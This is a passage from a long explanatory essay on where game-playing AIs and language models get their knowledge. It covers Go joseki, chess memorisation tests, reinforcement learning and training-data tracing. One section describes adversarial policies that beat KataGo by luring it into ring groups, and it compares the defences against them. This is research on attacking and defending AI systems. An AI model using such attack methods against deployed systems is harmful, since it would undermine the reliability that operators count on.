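But the transformer and KataGo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be a controlled test. The transformer had a different network design and was weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search. It might have learned the joseki with more self-play. Li played the flying dagger against it only once, and KataGo, which had trained on this joseki, assessed the transformer's moves. The release notes also don't give KataGo's scores in the flying dagger before and after that training. Shin Jinseo beat KataGo with this joseki in 2026, but he had a two-stone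 head start, so that game doesn't measure the training's effect either.

Even with a perfect comparison, people could still disagree about what humans had contributed. A starting position gives a program a place to practise from, but doesn't indicate which move is best or who is winning. A hint also suggests a move, though KataGo still had to test it. Starting positions and hints gave KataGo more specific help than tree search or convolution provides, but less specific help than an opening book would.

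### A 300-year-old problem as a starting position

KataGo's training on problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, shows how much a program can learn from a starting position without being given the answer. The problem fills most of the board with huge groups that threaten to capture each other. One is a large chain that the opponent could capture immediately but must leave until the right moment. Ordinary Go programs, including the standard version of KataGo, missed many of the key moves.

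Jane Street, the trading firm where KataGo began as a research project, describes a week of special training. About 70 percent of the self-play games started from positions in the problem. Of these, one in six began at the problem's initial position, and the rest began at later points in human solutions or in lines that KataGo preferred. KataGo did not receive the moves or evaluations that people believed were best.

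KataGo rediscovered many of the human moves, including one of the strangest, which it found only in the last few days of training. It also found apparent mistakes in human side variations and three new moves in the main line. The best human solution had Black winning by 3 points, but with the new moves KataGo predicted that White would win by 1 or 2. So a network that had failed on the problem could learn much of it once self-play started from the right positions.

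It is unclear how much the human variations helped in the week of training, because there was no comparison run that started only from the initial position. Jane Street lists as open questions whether such a run would explore enough and how much longer it would take. The network also began with all of KataGo's ordinary training, and nobody had repeated the week's training.

### Groups that form a ring

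The best-documented weakness of self-play programs involves groups of stones that form a closed loop. Wang, Gleave and colleagues discovered it by training an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The opponent got KataGo to form a ring around some of the opponent's stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring.

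The opponent won 97.3 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a level of play that the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes as superhuman. Yet the opponent generally played so badly that it lost to human amateurs. ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and several other strong programs had the same weakness as KataGo.

Nobody knows for certain why rings are so difficult. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu suggests that networks rely on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups. One such rule concerns eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. If the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to an eye, the eye is usually false and won't save the group. In a ring, however, the stones around such a point may also connect around the ring, so two apparently false eyes can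 keep the whole group alive. Ring groups are rare in self-play, so a network has few chances to learn this exception.

Researchers and KataGo's developers have tried several defences. In December 2022, KataGo began playing a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08 percent, from handmade positions with ring groups. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports tests of this defence and two others. The second defence trained a program and its attacker in turn for nine rounds. The third used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, to test whether convolution caused the problem. The researchers then trained a new attacker against each defence.

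| Defence | Games lost to the new attacker, at 65,536 visits per move |
|---|---|
| KataGo trained from handmade ring positions (network of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against an attacker | 42% |
| Vision transformer instead of convolution | 78% |

The percentages aren't a ranking of the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training. The first two defences did work against attacks the programs had already met. KataGo's defended networks, for example, held up well against the original attacker but lost to a new one that made a larger ring. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, and a program that had learned a general rule about rings should have too.

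The transformer's losses rule out convolution as the only cause. The researchers consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a program that always plays an equally strong copy of itself may never explore the positions that would correct its mistake. But Ju and colleagues' convolutional network, which had learned from human games, also lost about 70 percent of its games against the original attacker from positions with a ring. Human games may also contain too few rings, so the lack of examples could matter more than whether they come from people or self-play.

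Ju and colleagues' network, which combines convolutional and transformer layers, lost only 24 percent of those games, a large improvement from a change in design alone. However, they used an attacker trained against KataGo and did not train a new one against their own network. Earlier defences also did well in that kind of test.

*Positional adversarial training*, another page from the project, describes a weakness other than rings. An attacker gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit in a position where a rule against repetition stops it from recapturing. The attacker won 91 percent of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits per move, though deeper search made the attack much less effective. In one published game, KataGo opened well and estimated its winning chances at 98 percent by move 24, but still lost.

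By 2026 KataGo had become much better at judging rings, but developers had no reliable fix. Wu told Go Magic that the added examples had corrected KataGo's judgment of the vast majority of positions it used to misjudge. He still considers the research problem unsolved, because groups can combine in too many ways for the examples to cover. Work on particular blind spots continued through 2025, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a list of specially trained networks.

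KataGo itself adopted a transformer design in summer 2026. AI Sensei, a company that offers game analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, but gives no results for ring groups. The earlier transformer's losses are a reason to wait for a test with a newly trained attacker.

### Endgames with known answers

Claims about the best opening move usually rest on the judgement of another program, which may make the same errors. Late in the game, researchers can sometimes calculate which moves win. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used endgame puzzles in which safe stones divide the board into small, independent areas. An exact solver can analyse each area separately and combine the results to find every winning move.

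Searching 500 positions per move, KataGo played against the solver from positions that it could win with perfect play. It won 90.8 percent of games from the main set and all games from an easier set.

KataGo did worse on the 22 original puzzles, which experts had composed to be difficult and in which White wins by only half a point. Its strong network chose a winning move in 58 percent of them without search and in 74 percent with 100 visits. Searching much longer didn't solve the rest, and beyond a certain point the success rate fell. In one puzzle, KataGo spent almost all of a 25,600-visit search on a losing move. Husna and Müller infer that KataGo finds the right move largely by chance in several of these positions.

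These results don't give an error rate for openings. The puzzles depend on tiny differences that may seldom matter in a game, while an opening mistake may lose several points. But endgames should be relatively easy for self-play to learn, because the result is only a few moves away. Tian and colleagues found that ELF OpenGo learned moves 61–180 slightly sooner than moves 1–60. If KataGo can misjudge a position so close to the end even with a long search, its confidence in an opening move doesn't prove that the move is best.

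### Human blind spots

People also have blind spots, so these failures alone can't show that a program lacks an understanding people have. Professionals dismissed the early 3-3 invasion for generations, and they studied problem 120 for centuries without finding KataGo's new moves.

An exact solver has found a smaller human oversight. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines seven problems from a well-known book by the grandmaster Cho Chikun. The solvers' answers differed from the book's on two. In one, Cho had considered the alternative and rejected it because it saved the group but left less territory. In the other, the book gives a single correct first move, and the solvers proved that a second move also works. Shih and colleagues chose some of the problems because the answers differed, so two out of seven isn't an error rate for the book.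 Their solver's network also misjudged rare patterns, but the exact search corrected these errors.

Stronger evidence that people and programs differ is how they recover from mistakes. Wu says that ring groups can fool people at first, but people usually grasp the idea soon after someone explains it. KataGo trained on many examples and still failed when the rings changed. However, people don't always learn quickly in openings. For example, they neglected the early 3-3 invasion for a long time.

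Strong opening play is therefore good evidence that a program can handle the positions its opponents usually create, but much weaker evidence that it understands the principles behind them. The ladder and ring results show this most clearly, because the idea behind each pattern stays the same while its length or shape changes.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could turn the flying dagger case into a real experiment by starting with one network that had learned only from self-play and had never trained on outside positions. They would make 20 copies, divide them into four groups of five and give each copy the same amount of further training:

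| Group | Where the additional self-play games start |
|---|---|
| 1 | The empty board |
| 2 | Unusual positions that the program generated itself |
| 3 | Positions from human analysis of the flying dagger |
| 4 | The same human positions, with hinted moves |

They would then test every copy on flying dagger positions that none had seen. Several strong programs with different designs would play the positions to the end, to avoid relying on KataGo's evaluations alone.

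If the first group caught up with the others, the original network had only needed more self-play. If the second group did as well as the third, variety would matter more than human knowledge. If only the third and fourth groups improved, the improvement would have come from having people choose the positions, and any gap between those two groups would measure the value of the hints.

A separate test would show how general the network's knowledge is. Researchers could train a network on ladders of up to 20 moves and test it without search on ladders of 40 and 60, or train it on small rings and test it on large ones. They could also test beginners who had seen only five examples. If the network's accuracy fell from 95 percent on short ladders to 55 percent on long ones while the beginners' accuracy hardly changed, that would suggest the beginners had learned a rule and the network only particular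 cases. If both fell equally, the comparison would give no reason to deny that the network understands ladders.

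## Tracing knowledge in models trained on human text

AlphaGo Zero was trained without human games, so it can't have learned its joseki from them. This argument doesn't work for a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of mostly human writing. If a language model plays a good chess opening, it may have memorised the moves from game records or worked them out from more general knowledge. Researchers can't find out which by removing all the human writing from its training data, because that would leave no language model to test.

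According to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of web pages and e-books. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 80,000 years to read this much text. DeepSeek didn't deliberately include AI-written text, but it found that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. The model may therefore have learned from other AI systems as well as from people.

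### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

Researchers who can't see the training data can still estimate which chess positions it contains. Popular openings appear in countless books and game records, but a few random moves usually lead to a position that nobody has written about. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used this difference to test language models on three types of position, with 500 of each:

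- well-known positions, which each appear at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players
- positions after ten random legal moves by each side, none of which are in the database
- scrambled positions, with both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares

The models had to name the best move. The researchers used Stockfish to measure how many centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) each move lost, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000, the maximum. The table gives the average loss, with the share of illegal moves in brackets where the paper reports it. Four of the GPT-5 figures are calculated from the paper's averages and percentage changes.

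| Type of position | Gemini 3 Flash, little reasoning | Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | GPT-5, little reasoning | GPT-5, moderate reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 14 (0.2%) | 35 (2.2%) | 51 | 12 |
| After random moves | 207 (8.2%) | 434 (17.0%) | 493 | 72 |
| Scrambled | 729 (51.6%) | 830 (72.0%) | 846 | 299 |

The illegal moves are the best evidence that the models relied on familiar positions. The rules of chess are the same in every position, so a player who has fully learned them should be able to follow them in unfamiliar ones. Nearly half of Claude's illegal answers were not valid chess notation, which could be a formatting problem, but the pattern remained when Pleiss and colleagues scored the moves in a second notation.

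Move quality is harder to interpret because scrambled positions may be more difficult. Leela Chess Zero, which learned from self-play, also did better on some types of position than others, with average losses between 4 and 54 centipawns. Pleiss and colleagues did not test human players.

The study suggests that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. With little reasoning, GPT-5 lost about 16 times as many centipawns in scrambled positions as in well-known ones, and with moderate reasoning about 25 times as many. But the absolute gap shrank from about 795 centipawns to 287. In the positions after random moves, reasoning reduced the loss by 85 percent, which is hard to explain by recall alone. The newest model in the study dates from February 2026, so the results may not hold for later models.

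Language models also tend to choose the same opening. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had leading models from five companies play 40 chess games in each pairing. The models all favoured the Sicilian Defence, in which Black answers 1. e4 with 1...c5. AlphaZero's training runs, by contrast, split evenly in how they answered the Ruy Lopez. The language models probably favoured the same opening partly because they were trained on much of the same chess writing, although the Sicilian is also a good defence.

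The models' ranking stayed much the same when games started from 20 popular openings instead. Stockfish rated the players as roughly level early on, and the stronger models pulled ahead later. Illegal moves also came mainly in the later stages, when a game is less likely to follow a known one. A language model's opening moves are therefore a poor guide to how well it will play the rest of the game.

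### Chess with shuffled starting pieces

Chess960 makes memorised openings mostly useless by shuffling the pieces on each player's back row. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, used it to test a model whose training data they knew exactly. They trained a transformer on about 528 million positions from online games, each labelled with Stockfish's preferred move. The model wasn't trained on chess books or to predict the players' moves, but the positions still came from people's games.

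Before training, the researchers removed about 2.5 million positions with unusual sets of pieces, such as three white queens. The model still made legal moves in about 97 percent of such positions, so it had learned rules that worked for combinations of pieces it had never seen.

It also made reasonable first moves in Chess960. Its move matched Stockfish's first choice in 23 percent of the starting positions and was among Stockfish's top three in 52 percent. Neither program advanced a pawn by only one square, which leaves 12 moves. Choosing among these at random would give about 8 and 25 percent.

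The model did worse in whole games. In tournaments against weakened versions of Stockfish, it was rated 115 Elo points above the level-2 version in standard chess but 124 points below it in Chess960. Memorised opening moves can't fully explain this drop, because the researchers supplied the openings in both tournaments. The standard games began from known openings, and the Chess960 games began after full-strength Stockfish had played ten moves for each side. The model probably also relied on patterns that usually arise later in standard games.

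Its ratings for the two games on the chess site Lichess were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that its opponents there, many of them human, also depend on memorised openings and familiar patterns. If so, shuffling the pieces would handicap both sides.

A high score on chess puzzles doesn't require broad knowledge of chess either. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained a small model only on positions and their best moves, mostly from 13 million puzzles. The model found the right move in 84.6 percent of positions from a set of checkmate puzzles. ChessGPT, a model more than 100 times larger that had also read chess websites and commentary, scored 27.9 percent with one attempt. Tang attributes such scores largely to pattern-matching. But the main puzzle collection contained none of the test positions, so the small model had at least learned patterns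 that applied to new positions.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Developers usually start by training a language model to predict text, which they call pretraining. They then train the resulting base model further for particular tasks, often by having it imitate worked solutions written by people. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that skipped this imitation step. After pretraining, it learned to reason by reinforcement learning, mainly from whether its final answers were correct.

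For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked them. Leaving aside a separate reward for using the right format, a correct answer earned a reward *r* of 1 and a wrong one 0. The training then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an *A* of about 1.73, so training makes it more likely. Each wrong answer has an *A* of about −0.58, so training makes it less likely. If all 16 are wrong, there is no difference between them to learn from.

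The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers became longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek had not shown it examples of this behaviour during reinforcement learning.

However, the base model had already been trained on many examples before that stage began. DeepSeek says that the web pages and books contained a large amount of written reasoning, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. Despite its name, R1-Zero is more like AlphaGo Master than AlphaGo Zero in that it learned from human material first and from results afterwards.

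### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this kind of training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. They let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measure is called pass@k, where *k* is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*,

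pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters how many attempts a model gets. Suppose a test has two problems, A and B:

| Model | Success per attempt on A | Success per attempt on B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks much better with one attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve B.

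Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Reinforcement learning improved results with one attempt, but the base models overtook the trained ones as the number of attempts grew. In one mathematics test, a base model with 128 attempts per problem solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than the trained one. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the solutions to 25 very hard problems that the base model had answered correctly. For 24 of them, at least one solution used valid reasoning.

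By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions did better than its base model at every number of attempts, and those solutions were the obvious source of its new abilities.

Given enough attempts, a base model could produce any solution by chance, but Yue and colleagues used at most a few thousand. The base models therefore started much closer to the solutions than AlphaGo Zero did to its joseki, which random play would almost never have produced.

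Critics reply that reinforcement learning can combine old abilities into new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) presents theory and experiments in which models learned to solve complex problems by improving at the individual steps. Suppose a solution has five steps and the base model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. It will complete all five about once in 100,000 attempts, so even 1,024 attempts will probably all fail. If training raises each step to 90 percent, the model will succeed 59 percent of the time.

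This can work only if training rewards the right steps often enough. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning finds the correct combination if choosing the right steps makes the right answer sufficiently more likely. With a poor base model, reinforcement learning can fail to learn even very simple combinations, because a correct step too rarely leads to a correct result.

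The loss of old abilities may also be avoidable. If a model solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts, about 85 percent of groups of 16 answers will contain no correct answer, so training may never reinforce the rare solution. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a remedy on 3,000 problems. This method keeps the model close to its base version on risky problems and trains it normally on the others. It preserved the rare solutions, while a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer solve some problems that the base model could.

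These replies show that the limits Yue and colleagues observed don't apply to all reinforcement learning. Researchers still disagree about whether a new combination of known steps counts as a new ability. None of these experiments identifies where the base model got the steps. Even if the base model could already produce every solution, it may have learned some of them by generalising from many texts, none of which contained the solution.

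### Matching answers to training documents

One way to look for a source is to search the training data for the model's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (2025) introduced a system that does this within seconds or less for the OLMo language models, whose developers publish all their training data. It relies on an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so that it can look up a phrase without reading everything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the main steps:

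1. Split the model's answer into tokens.
2. From the start of each word, find the longest passage that also appears in the training data.
3. Adjust the ends of the passages so that they don't cut words in half.
4. Discard any passage that lies inside a longer match.

The system then shows documents that contain the longest and most distinctive matches. In one example, an answer about the singer Celine Dion includes the words "Born on March 30, 1968, in", which also appear in the training data.

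A match between a model's output and a training document proves that the words were available to the model, but not that the model learned them from that document. Dozens of biographies may give the same date, and the model might have written the same sentence even if any one of them had been missing from its training data. The only direct test would be to remove the documents, retrain the model and see whether its answer changed.

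A missing match is even weaker evidence, because the model may have learned the fact from a paraphrase or a text in another language. The search could find thousands of chess games that begin with the Sicilian Defence, but it wouldn't show whether the model had memorised those games or learned why the moves were good. It would probably find no match for a strong move in a scrambled position, even if the model had learned the relevant tactic from a book.

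### Asking the model where it learned something

A language model can name a source when asked, but ordinary pretraining doesn't require it to keep track of which document taught it what. It produces the name the same way it produces any other answer. If someone asks where it learned the Sicilian Defence, it might name a famous chess book because people often mention that book when they discuss the opening. The answer would sound just as convincing if the book weren't in the training data.

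*DebugLM* (2026) describes a method for training a model to identify which dataset an answer draws on, by adding labels to the training data. The researchers can check the model's output because they know the correct labels. They compared the method with several ways of finding the source afterwards, including a search for shared words. That search failed completely on one dataset because its short answers had few words to match.

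But the labels identify a whole dataset, not the document behind a particular answer. The researchers also tested the model on examples they had kept out of training. A correct label on one of these examples shows that the model can recognise which dataset the example resembles. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the model remembers where it learned the answer. Success with labelled data is also no reason to trust a model trained without labels.

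### The unit distance conjecture

A model that finds a new result can't have copied the answer from its training text, because nobody had written it down. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős found arrangements in which the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than *n*, and conjectured that no arrangement could make that number grow much faster.

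The model proved that for some fixed number ε above zero, there are ever larger sets of *n* points with at least n¹⁺ᵋ such pairs. If ε were 0.1, making *n* 1,000 times larger would roughly double the guaranteed number of pairs per point. Under Erdős's conjecture, the number of pairs per point would eventually grow more slowly than any fixed power of *n*.

The model could not have copied this result from its training data, since mathematicians had believed the opposite for nearly 80 years. But the proof used techniques from algebraic number theory, an established field. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, applying these existing tools to this kind of problem appears to be new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told the magazine that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

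The model therefore probably learned the tools from human mathematics and found a new use for them. Mathematicians often make discoveries this way too. But the novelty of the proof doesn't show how much of the reasoning behind it was already in the training data. Some texts may have linked the two fields or suggested a similar construction for another problem.

### What would settle the question

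Researchers could answer a small version of the question by removing one opening from a language model's training data. The Berlin Defence would be a good choice, because two of AlphaZero's four training runs came to prefer it without human games. They could train five models on each of three collections of text:

| Collection | What the researchers remove |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| Without the Berlin | Every game, article and discussion that includes the defence |
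| Control | The same amount of other chess writing |

They would first record how often each model plays the Berlin Defence, then give all 15 the same reinforcement learning, rewarding only wins at chess. Suppose that before reinforcement learning, the full and control models play the Berlin in 40 percent of suitable positions, and the models trained without writing about it play it in 2 percent. The difference would show that the full and control models had learned to play the Berlin from that writing. If the other models reached 40 percent after reinforcement learning, they would have found the defence without that writing, though still with help from other chess texts.

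The researchers could also ask each model where it learned the defence. If models often named a book that the researchers had removed, their answers would be poor evidence of where their knowledge came from.

The hardest part would be removing every trace of the opening. Mészáros and colleagues could filter their data with a simple program because each example was a chess position. In ordinary text, the Berlin may appear under another name, in another language or through a different move order. The experiment would be even harder for the unit distance proof. Removing all the algebraic number theory the proof relied on might make the model worse at mathematics in general, so a failure to find the proof would be difficult to interpret.
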